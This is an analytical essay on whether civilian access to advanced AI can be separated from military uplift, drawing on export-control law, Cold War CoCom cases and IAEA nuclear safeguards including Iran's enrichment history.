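# Can beneficial access to advanced AI be separated from military uplift?

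## What separating civilian benefit from military use would require

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Examples include reactors, rockets, satellites, fast computers, encryption software and artificial intelligence. Countries that lead in such technology generally want to sell or share it abroad without arming a rival. Since the early Cold War, their governments have tried to do this through performance thresholds (technical figures, such as the speed of a chip, above which an item needs a licence), promises from buyers, inspections and deliberately weakened civilian versions. Advanced AI raises the same problem. A model that helps a foreign hospital read scans may also help foreign military planners, and it is far from obvious that anyone can supply the first use without the second.

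The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, part of the main US export rules, defines a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as terrorist, military or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones. Many ordinary goods fit that definition, so it does little to separate civilian from military use. Military uplift is a more useful concept. It means the military ability a state or group gains from access, beyond what it would have had without it.

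The effect of refusing a sale depends on what the buyer would use instead. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that Ukraine's forces deploy small AI models, roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on cheap processors about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a high-end AI chip. Refusing H200s to an army that works this way would do little to limit its use of these small models. Refusal also has little effect where there is foreign availability, meaning a supply of an equivalent item from sources outside the control. The seller then loses a customer, and the buyer is delayed by perhaps a few weeks.

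### Listing an item, a user or a use

The basic tool is the export licence, a government's permission to send an item, software or know-how to a foreign person or country, often with conditions. The US Bureau of Industry and Security handled about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days for each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. An exporter may need a licence because of what the item is, who will receive it, or what the recipient will do with it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains how American law handles each.

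Item controls cover products that meet listed technical specifications, so an official can test a product before it leaves the country without knowing anything about the buyer. User controls apply to buyers named on a list. The United States, for example, put the Chinese chip firm Cambricon on its Entity List after alleging that the firm had sought American goods for China's military modernisation. A front company that is not on the list evades user controls until someone traces its ownership.

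Use controls include the catch-all, which covers unlisted goods if the exporter knows they will go into missiles or into nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability of such use or deliberately avoids finding out. The bureau can also tell a company that a particular deal needs a licence. The weakness of use controls is that the exporter has to predict how the goods will be used from paperwork and the customer's manner.

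AI models fit these categories awkwardly. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that existing lists cover software "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item and technology "required" for its controlled performance. A basic learning algorithm has too many applications to meet either test. A data set collected and labelled for one military purpose is more likely to meet one, and many arms makers prepare their own data, so controls could apply there. General-purpose models sold off the shelf are harder to control. Brockmann concludes that controls cannot cover all of them without seriously disrupting AI development and trade, and notes that states have never agreed which military uses of AI deserve special restriction. Software in the public domain is generally exempt, which matters for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can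 download and run.

An end-use check supports the licence. It is an enquiry or visit, before or after shipment, to see who has an item and what it is used for. It is mainly aimed at diversion, which happens when an item passes from its declared civilian user or use to another.

### Three routes from access to military strength

AI access can add to a country's military strength by three routes, and controls have very different purchase on them.

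One kind of military uplift is direct help with weapons, such as guidance for a drone, calculations for a warhead, or working code for an attack on a network. Gupta and Reddie describe *Zhousidun*, a data set of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Controls can target this kind of help because its subject matter is often recognisable, as it is in a request, data set or finished model about destroyer radars. But the same examples suggest that a competent state can build many such systems at home with modest hardware, so the uplift from foreign access may be smallest where controls are easiest to target.

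Another route to military uplift is general help with the ordinary work of an armed force, such as drafting orders, writing software, planning fuel and spare parts, translating documents and sifting intelligence reports. The broader a military task is, the less its content distinguishes it from civilian work, and for these tasks the difference is almost nil. A delivery schedule for four hundred lorries looks much the same whether a supermarket chain or a supply corps asks for it. Controls on this help can therefore target only who the user is or where the system runs.

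The remaining way civilian AI can strengthen a military is through the economy. AI that makes a country richer and its factories more productive also enlarges the tax base and the industry behind its armed forces. No control can prevent this without also reducing the civilian benefit, because growth is a large part of what civilian access is for. American officials have usually denied that they are trying to limit a rival's growth. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford thesis, quotes Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen saying in 2023 that export controls were "not designed" to stifle China's economic modernisation. It also quotes analysts who thought the 2022 chip controls would stifle it. A government that decides to hold back a rival's whole economy is no longer trying to separate civilian benefit from military use. The question of separation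 therefore concerns weapons help and general military help.

### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives the most systematic explanation of why states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. It argues that being dual-use is a matter of degree along two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether the two uses share a development path, how owners deploy the technology, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It rises with the range of uses and falls as cost per unit rises. When integration is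 high, inspection is dangerous for the inspected side because inspectors also see things the deal doesn't cover, including other weapons and trade secrets.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles and space launchers since 1970: agreements, with varied means of checking | Warships: agreements that states checked with their own intelligence |
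| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons: proposals, no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe expect the best prospects for arms control in the top left of this table and call the bottom right a "dead zone". In the other two corners, states face one serious problem but can usually work around it. They can accept inspectors at nuclear plants because the visits reveal little about tanks or aircraft. They can do without inspectors for battleships because the guns and armour are visible from outside the yard.

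Their evidence covers 24 weapons technologies in 29 periods. States reached or imposed some agreement in all 18 periods when military and civilian uses were easy to tell apart, but in only 4 of the 11 when they were hard to tell apart. One of those four agreements was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The pattern is striking, but the two scholars judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and they concede that other causes may explain the result in several cases.

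Technologies can also move between the corners. A 1964 American proposal to freeze ballistic missiles failed largely because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted inspectors at both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known pads, and American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections. Satellites became harder to separate from weapons once a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons ended without an agreement.

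Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign of military use would be hidden in source code, and states would refuse to let others inspect that code for fear of exposing everything else connected to it. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of possession, though this would mean acting only after the damage is done.

The forecast deserves some caution as a guide to access because it concerns treaties between rivals, each of which must consent to inspection. A supplier, by contrast, can make monitoring a condition of supply, and if it runs the AI system on its own computers, it already sees the requests. Vaynman and Volpe also leave components and enabling technologies, such as microprocessors, out of their data because these are not weapons in themselves. They expect that most would count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, so including them would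 probably not have made the forecast more optimistic.

Kot adds that the ease of distinguishing civilian from military use depends on the country as well as the technology. An outsider has less reason to trust a civilian label on the same chip in a country where private firms must serve the state's aims and civilian and military industry are closely linked. Kot's evidence is a single case, American controls on China since the 1990s, but the point seems right. It explains why a supplier may sensibly treat two buyers of the same product differently.

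### The claim that military and civilian AI are inseparable

Some writers, such as Dasdan (2025) in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, go further and argue that separation is impossible. Dasdan calls civilian and military AI research "completely inseparable" because both use the same models, training methods and hardware. On this view, restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is structurally impossible, and every civilian advance immediately strengthens the military. Dasdan contrasts this with nuclear programmes, where uranium's enrichment level gives inspectors a visible signal.

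For basic research and general-purpose models, the claim is close to right. No one knows how to train a model that helps a logistics company but would not help an army's logistics corps. But Dasdan describes the two as "identical technologies with different deployment contexts", and user lists, use controls and inspections have always addressed deployment context. The word "immediately" is also too strong. A better system for translating drug leaflets may make a country, and in time its army, richer, but it does not guide a missile. The argument fails to distinguish this economic route from the other two.

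Vaynman and Volpe class civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, while Dasdan classes them as separable. Both are accurate, because the plant looks the same from outside but inspectors with access can measure the uranium's enrichment. Much of the separability therefore came from the inspection system. Whether AI has any comparable signal is an open question, which simply stating that its uses are inseparable does not address.

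The opposing view is that some capabilities are easier to separate than others. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a survey of the kinds of AI found in armed forces, argues against regulating "AI" as such because the word covers too many different systems. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) makes a similar distinction for hacking. A developer can limit a model's general usefulness, which is crude and harms other users, or limit only its cyber abilities, which is narrower but may need further research. The second option is a capability-specific control, meaning a measure that blocks or removes one ability of an AI model and leaves the rest.

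How well civilian benefit can be separated from military use also depends on the form of access. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money they earn. Someone who ships chips can count them and ask where they are, but cannot tell from the chips what runs on them. Someone who publishes an open-weight model cannot recall it or see how it is later used. Under structured access, a company keeps the model on its own machines and lets customers use it through a service the company controls, so it can see each request and cut a customer off. *Structured access* (2022) describes controls on who may use a system, for what purpose and with which capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a refinement in which the provider checks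 a user's permission only when the user tries to use a dual-use capability, so that many more people can use everything else.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, explains the reasoning behind such schemes. Whether it is safe to answer a question about the surface proteins of viruses depends on who is asking and why, which can't be determined from the question alone. A verified identity or a biosafety certificate can help. Requiring credentials also makes it harder for an attacker to split a dangerous question into innocent-looking ones, since those would need credentials too. However, the proposal is an untested concept, and its examples come from biology, where the concern is users without credentials. Scientists at a state laboratory would have excellent credentials, but verifying them would not reveal where the results go afterwards.

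### Signal, leakage and lost benefit

Comparing controls as different as a uranium inspection and a chip licence requires knowing the same three things about each: what signal officials or suppliers could observe, what military use gets past the control (leakage), and what legitimate civilian use it blocks or degrades (lost benefit).

Separating civilian benefit from military use first requires a signal of danger, because officials seldom observe the danger itself. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI cited help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as the danger, but its trigger was the use of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. Gupta and Reddie object that harmful systems fall below such a threshold while large harmless ones exceed it.

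Reducing leakage also tends to increase lost benefit, and vice versa. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and treats it as unavoidable, though better-targeted restrictions can reduce it. The tradeoff is severe when wrongdoers are rare, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose 10,000 buyers apply for access and 1% of them, 100 buyers, would divert it to a military user. Suppose also that officials have a check that catches 90% of the diverters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. They would stop 90 diverters and miss 10, but they would also refuse 495 of the 9,900 honest buyers. About 85% of the 585 refusals would therefore go to honest buyers.

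If the officials become stricter, so that they catch 99% of diverters and wrongly flag 20% of honest buyers, they miss only one diverter but refuse 1,980 honest buyers. For each of the nine extra diverters they catch, they refuse another 165 honest buyers. Whether that is justified depends on what one diverter can do. If access means a few chips, ten leaks out of a hundred may be tolerable. If it means a copy of a model's weights, a single leak may defeat the control entirely, because the holder can copy them at will. Diverters can also try again. If each of the hundred applied three times under different names, and officials using the original check judged each application independently, about 27 would get through at least once.

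Real checks are much more limited than this hypothetical one. In fiscal year 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks worldwide, only 54 of them before shipment. The rest could detect a diversion but not prevent it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports 174 post-shipment checks in fiscal year 2024 on about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or roughly one check per ten thousand exports. The export total includes all goods, and staff choose the riskier ones to check, so sensitive goods are presumably checked at a higher rate.

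After such a visit, the officer gives one of three ratings: favourable, unfavourable, or unverified, which means the officer could not find the buyer or could not get in. The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks the bureau selected in China and Hong Kong over five years were still open in its records. Staff had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 others, the result was unsatisfactory, but the bureau had not put the Chinese party on its watch list.

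## The Cold War embargo and civilian end-use promises

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on trade with the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. They wanted to sell trucks, machine tools and computers to the Soviet Union for civilian industry while withholding militarily useful technology. Officials often had to ask Soviet buyers how they would use the goods and decide whether to believe them.

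### How CoCom handled civilian sales

*Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes in detail how CoCom worked. The members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met in Paris under an informal and largely secret agreement. CoCom had no treaty behind it and could not punish members that broke its rules. At first, US aid held the arrangement together. In 1949, aid to Western Europe was worth more than three times those countries' trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

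CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as jet engines, computers and machine tools. Members agreed not to sell some of these items without special permission and to sell others only up to a set quantity. They could sell the rest if the exporting government monitored how the buyer used them and reported to CoCom. Many entries contained a performance threshold. For example, the American list, which largely matched CoCom's, controlled vertical hydraulic presses only if their rated force exceeded 10,000 tons.

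A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek an exception. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for current US controls on China, the applicant had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that military use was unlikely. Any member could block a sale because approval had to be unanimous, but members seldom did. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, CoCom approved 836 and rejected 31, and the rest were withdrawn or still pending. The United States objected to 30 of the 31, although American exporters made more than a third of the requests. A government could also declare a national interest and sell despite a refusal, but members did this only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, they avoided submitting awkward cases to CoCom.

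The Pentagon judged civilian sales by asking whether the quantity suited the stated purpose, whether the buyer did military work, and whether the buyer could divert the item undetected. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought the buyer's civilian needs were also a useful guide. For example, the Soviet oil industry badly needed drill bits, so Soviet planners had little reason to use a drill-bit plant for anything else. The threat of losing future sales might also deter diversion. But Soviet priorities could change after delivery, and OTA concluded that neither promises nor monitoring could remove the risk.

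### The Kama River truck plant

In 1969 the Soviet Union announced plans for a factory on the Kama River that would make 150,000 trucks a year (CIA, *The Kama Truck Complex*, 1972). Western firms supplied equipment and engineering help worth nearly $1.3 billion, about $500 million of it from American companies. Production began in 1976. At the end of 1979, American intelligence identified Kama trucks among the Soviet forces invading Afghanistan.

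The Soviet Union had not broken any promise about the trucks. The agreement for American help placed no restriction on their use, according to Farnsworth's 1980 *New York Times* report, *Soviet Is Using Trucks U.S. Technology Built in Afghan Operations*. The Americans did monitor a large computer at the plant. Its supplier periodically sent the Commerce Department thick stacks of printouts recording how the factory allocated computer time, but OTA had good reason to believe that officials made spot checks at most. Even a careful reading would have shown only what the computer was doing, not who received the trucks.

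The evidence of military use is strong. The CIA's *Truck Production at the Soviet Kama River Plant* (1985) estimates that the Soviet armed forces received 45,000 to 65,000 Kama trucks by the end of 1984, or roughly a tenth of production. These deliveries rose steeply after the plant introduced an all-wheel-drive model in 1981. Soviet officials said this model was mainly for farms and remote industries, while the CIA believed it was primarily for the army. In 1983, about 65% of the trucks used by the Soviet transport forces the agency studied in East Germany were from Kama. The larger model carried 60% more than the five-ton trucks it replaced, without needing more drivers or fuel.

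The military uplift was smaller than these numbers suggest, because the army would have had other trucks without the plant. It already took 20 to 25% of Soviet truck production in the 1970s, and it would presumably have kept drawing on older factories. The plant gave it better trucks sooner. The CIA judged that Western help brought the plant into operation at least five years earlier than Soviet industry could have managed alone. The agency also believed the plant was not producing engines for tanks or other armoured vehicles, despite reports that it had cast some experimentally.

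Refusing the sale would have meant giving up a large benefit. About a tenth of the trucks went abroad, so around four-fifths went to Soviet civilian users. Soviet economists expected the new diesel engines to save 10 million tonnes of fuel a year once 1.5 million vehicles had them. No end-use check could have separated this benefit from the military one, because a general-purpose truck does the same job for a building site as for a supply column.

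### The Bryant grinders

In 1972 the Nixon administration allowed the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company to sell the Soviet Union machines for making miniature precision ball bearings. Missile guidance systems use gyroscopes to track direction, and uneven bearings make a gyroscope drift, which sends the missile off course. Better bearings could therefore make missiles more accurate, but they are also useful in civilian instruments.

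Critics of the sale thought it had helped the Soviet missile program. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, an article on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, states that the Soviet Union imported 164 of the machines and calls them critical to missile guidance. WeaponsMan, a blog on military matters, quotes another critic who wrote that the Soviets had sought the technology in the early 1960s but were refused. On this account, the 1972 sale allowed them to make their missiles more accurate and to fit each with several independently targeted warheads. Lind and Mastanduno write more cautiously that the machines "likely" helped.

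The proposed mechanism is sound, but the evidence for it is thin. The Soviet Union needed the machines, bought them and later improved its missiles. It was already flight-testing missiles with multiple warheads in 1973, which left little time to install machines licensed the year before and put their bearings into service. Accuracy also depends on gyroscope design and the guidance computer. To show that the grinders made the difference, someone would need to compare bearings from missiles built before and after the sale, or find Soviet records of where the bearings went.

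OTA lists Bryant among the licensing decisions that critics later attacked, some for misjudging the military risk and others for misjudging foreign availability. Inspecting the buyer would not easily settle either question. A visitor to the bearing factory would have seen the grinders making bearings, as one would expect from the application. Any military use would have begun after the bearings left the factory.

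### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The third sale involved outright deception. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines that CoCom rules prohibited. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Norway's trade ministry listed Kongsberg's contribution as spare parts for a civilian facility, and Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as an older model that CoCom did not control.

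Officials in both countries evidently relied on these descriptions. But the Japanese description concerned the machine itself, so a competent engineer could have tested it before shipment, which made it much easier to check than a promise about where ball bearings would end up. The suppliers also knew what they had sold, since they kept adjusting the software at Soviet facilities between 1982 and 1984.

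The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, which used them to make submarine propellers. Precise milling gives large blades a smoother and more exact shape, which makes them quieter in the water. Lind and Mastanduno write that American analysts discovered the advanced propellers in 1987 and that an investigation traced them to the two firms.

This evidence is stronger than in the Bryant case because it connects the machines to a particular yard and military product. It is less certain how much quieter the machines made the submarines. Soviet submarines began getting quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and much of a submarine's noise comes from machinery inside the hull. French firms had also sold the Soviets similar milling equipment. Lind and Mastanduno describe the submarines as harder to track in one place and untrackable in another, and the milder description is easier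 to defend.

### List growth, porousness and cost

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom, the first being that export controls tend to expand. Civilian industry supports military power, so officials can nearly always find a reason to control more of it. Governments are also tempted to use controls to punish unrelated conduct, and politicians attack officials for approving a harmful sale far more often than for refusing a harmless one. In the 1980s, for example, the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

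The CoCom list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 170 by August 1954 and 149 by 1976. These counts are only a rough guide, since a single entry for computers can cover most of an industry, but they suggest that controls expand in a crisis and contract when relations improve. List growth explains little about the three sales, because Washington approved the Kama and Bryant exports while it was relaxing controls, and the rules already covered the Toshiba machines.

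The second lesson is that CoCom was porous, and the evidence supports the two scholars more strongly on this point. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were trying to obtain foreign technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. A National Academies panel identified legal sales as another channel, in addition to espionage and diversion. Better policing might have stopped the Toshiba shipment, but it would not have stopped the Kama or Bryant exports, which had government approval.

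The third lesson is that export controls can strain alliances. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies with commercial ties to American firms from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) recounts that governments and firms in France, Britain, West Germany and Italy defied the order. Reagan withdrew it that November, after the allies agreed to little more than a set of joint studies.

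Uneven enforcement also encouraged other sellers to break the rules. Toshiba had turned down Soviet requests until it learned of the French sales. Uneven enforcement weakened the embargo on Kama too. After Soviet actions in Afghanistan and Poland, the United States stopped supplying the plant, but the Soviets found computer parts in Western Europe and bought an engine assembly line from Fiat. The CIA found that the embargo caused only short-term disruption and some delay to production. European and Japanese firms had supplied about 60% of the plant's original foreign equipment, so an American refusal in the early 1970s might not have achieved much more.

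### The case that CoCom bought time

Many of CoCom's defenders would accept most of this. They claim that the controls slowed the Soviet Union down, even though they did not keep Western technology out. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Galeev and Sastry also judge that CoCom broadly worked, despite the many evasions they list. The Heritage Foundation went further, saying that American superiority in military technology perhaps did more than anything else to defeat the Soviet Union. But the United States might have kept that superiority by inventing faster, rather than through the embargo.

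The sales give some support to the more modest claim. If Western equipment brought Kama forward by at least five years, a refusal by every supplier could have delayed it by about as long. Critics of the Bryant sale also imply, probably unintentionally, that the earlier refusal had been effective for roughly a decade. The Soviets would hardly have needed a false description for the Toshiba machines if they could have bought equivalents freely. We cannot determine from this evidence how long the submarines or missiles would have taken without the Western machines.

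Official estimates of the overall delay are not much help. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The estimates differ widely for the late 1970s, though they may cover different products. Both come from a department that generally favoured strict controls.

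Lind and Mastanduno think that the Soviet economy's failings probably did more than CoCom to preserve the Western lead. The Kama truck plant, for example, bought 86 automatic riveting machines for about $3.2 million, and most were out of action within two years because of abuse, vandalism and theft. Soviet ministries and intelligence services also competed for the same Western computers. But the armed forces had priority for the best workers and equipment, and OTA warned against assuming that they would waste technology as Kama did. Soviet inefficiency may therefore have limited the civilian benefit of Western sales more than the military benefit.

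## Nuclear power: enrichment limits and inspections

CoCom's members often had little evidence beyond a Soviet buyer's word of how it would use a machine, but suppliers of nuclear technology eventually asked for more. They offered reactors, fuel and training to countries without nuclear weapons, which agreed in return to let inspectors measure their nuclear material. This arrangement has continued for three decades since CoCom ended, and some proposals for sharing the benefits of AI use it as a model.

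### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

President Eisenhower proposed the exchange in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, both promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the exchange law. Members other than the five recognised nuclear powers give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible.

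Enrichment and reprocessing plants are more sensitive than reactors because they can produce bomb material as well as serve civilian industry. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from the 0.7% found in nature to 3–5% for most power reactors or about 90% for weapons. A reprocessing plant extracts the plutonium that forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) notes that Article IV can cover these plants as well as reactors, which two critics call a "giant loophole".

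India took the plutonium route and began before the treaty existed. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later named CIRUS. The United States supplied the reactor's heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on unenriched uranium. India promised both countries to use what they supplied only for peaceful purposes, and neither asked for inspections. India then built its own reprocessing plant, extracted plutonium from CIRUS fuel and exploded it under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974.

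Indian officials called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said they had kept their promise. The claim sounded less absurd then than it does now, because both superpowers had experimented with using nuclear explosives to dig canals and reservoirs. But the same explosives could also destroy a city. The promise prohibited a purpose rather than an object or an activity, so India could simply say the explosion had a peaceful purpose.

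Suppliers responded by tightening their terms. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 the United States began to require inspections at all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those the customer had built itself. The group adopted the same rule in 1992. The United States also opposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. According to Miller, it at least partly succeeded in stopping the exports or strengthening the safeguards on them in every case.

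A civilian buyer loses fairly little when suppliers withhold enrichment and reprocessing plants. A country with a few reactors can seldom justify its own plants on economic grounds, and it can buy fuel abroad. In 2017, thirty-one countries ran nuclear power stations, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Russia has long supplied enriched fuel with its reactors and taken the used fuel back. The customer gets electricity without a plant that could make bomb material, though it becomes dependent on the supplier.

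### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's system for checking that nuclear material stays in civilian use. A country first declares its nuclear sites and material. The standard agreement for treaty members covers all nuclear material in the country, wherever it came from. The country also submits the design of each plant, and inspectors compare the drawings with the actual pipes and tanks.

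The operator then keeps accounts for each part of the plant, much as a warehouse does:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors test these accounts by counting and weighing containers, measuring the radiation from them and sending samples to a laboratory. Between visits they rely on cameras and tamper-evident seals. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they lose what they call continuity of knowledge and may have to measure the material again.

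The amount unaccounted for is rarely zero, because material sticks to pipes and every instrument has some error. The IAEA judges discrepancies against a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. India's 1974 device reportedly used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, which gives some support to critics who consider the official quantities too high.

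Accounting works well for a reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel rods, but less well for a plant that handles powders and liquids. If a large reprocessing plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured the flow to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The accounts alone could not reveal the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb, though cameras and sensors inside the plant partly make up for this.

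The timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should detect a missing significant quantity. It is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a country could quickly make into bomb parts. Materials that need further processing have longer goals, with three months for plutonium still inside used fuel and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Even prompt detection provides only a warning, which other governments then have to act on.

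These limits and inspections cover only material that a country has declared, a weakness that Iraq exposed. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, even though IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites throughout. Miller judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work. A 1983 CIA report had found no identifiable weapons programme and wrongly expected Iraq to need a foreign reactor, preferably one for generating power.

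The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which countries declare their uranium mines, their manufacture of centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) and their related research, in addition to their nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium. The protocol makes a secret plant harder to hide, but inspectors still need a reason to look in the right area, often information from a national intelligence agency.

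### Enrichment level as a signal

Enrichment level is an unusually good signal of military use because a country can't easily disguise it. In January 2023, inspectors' samples from Fordow, an Iranian plant that was supposed to be enriching uranium to 60%, contained particles at 83.7%. Iran attributed this to unintended fluctuations but could not deny the measurement. Proposed inspections of computing centres would need a comparable signal of military use.

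The percentage is a poor guide, however, to how much work remains before a country has weapons-grade material. Engineers measure that work in separative work units. To make *P* kilograms of product, a plant takes in *F* kilograms of feed and leaves *T* kilograms of depleted waste, called tails. If *x*<sub>P</sub>, *x*<sub>F</sub> and *x*<sub>T</sub> are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, the work is:

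*W* = *P*·*V*(*x*<sub>P</sub>) + *T*·*V*(*x*<sub>T</sub>) − *F*·*V*(*x*<sub>F</sub>), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]

Because no uranium disappears, the quantities of feed and tails satisfy *F* = *P* + *T* and *F*·*x*<sub>F</sub> = *P*·*x*<sub>P</sub> + *T*·*x*<sub>T</sub>. With tails of 0.3%, making one kilogram of 90% uranium takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium and about 193 units of work. Starting from 5% uranium, it takes only 19 kilograms of feed and 56 units. The other 137 units, or 71% of the total, are needed to reach 5%.

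The table shows the same calculation for one significant quantity, about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. The last column assumes a small plant of 200 centrifuges, each doing five units of work a year, which is plausible for Iran's more advanced machines.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Share of work already done | Work remaining | Time for 200 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 6,060 kg | 0% | 5,360 units | 5.4 years |
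| 5% | 530 kg | 71% | 1,540 units | 18 months |
| 20% | 127 kg | 90% | 510 units | 6 months |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 126 units | 46 days |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and most of them have to be removed. At 5% enrichment only 19 remain for each atom of uranium-235, and at 20% only 4. The amount of material also shrinks, from six tonnes to the weight of a small person. The enrichment times understate how long a country would need to get a bomb, because they leave out rearranging the centrifuges, turning uranium gas into metal and building the weapon.

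A limit on enrichment level is therefore weak without limits on the uranium stock and the number of centrifuges. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year. A plant that could enrich this much uranium to 5% could instead use the same effort to produce about 27 significant quantities of uranium enriched to 90%. Every sample from the plant might show ordinary reactor fuel until its owner decided to enrich further.

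Some civilian uses also involve enrichment well above 5%. Research reactors that make medical isotopes often run on uranium enriched to just under 20%, so a country can do nine-tenths of the work towards weapons-grade uranium and still have a credible civilian reason. Enrichment to 60% is a much clearer sign of military intent, because this material has very few civilian uses, but by then only 2% of the work remains.

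Measuring enrichment also doesn't help inspectors detect plutonium production. The CIRUS reactor ran on natural uranium, so even a perfect enrichment meter would have shown nothing wrong. And inspectors can't measure enrichment at a plant they haven't found. Miller cites research by the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp showing that a country with modest skills can build its own centrifuges, that they give off almost no detectable signs, and that most countries that developed their own did so secretly.

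### Iran

Iran has tested every part of this system. In 2015 it agreed with the United States, Russia, China and three European powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep at most 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. That much gas contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what the IAEA estimates one bomb would need. Iran also cut the number of its working centrifuges and applied the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could check its enrichment level, stockpile and enrichment capacity, all of which the deal limited.

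The United States withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. In early 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60%. Inspectors lost access to some places but continued to measure the enriched uranium and reported the growing stock every quarter. Foreign governments had years of warning from these reports but failed to agree on a response that stopped the enrichment.

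In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since then. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, caused further damage.

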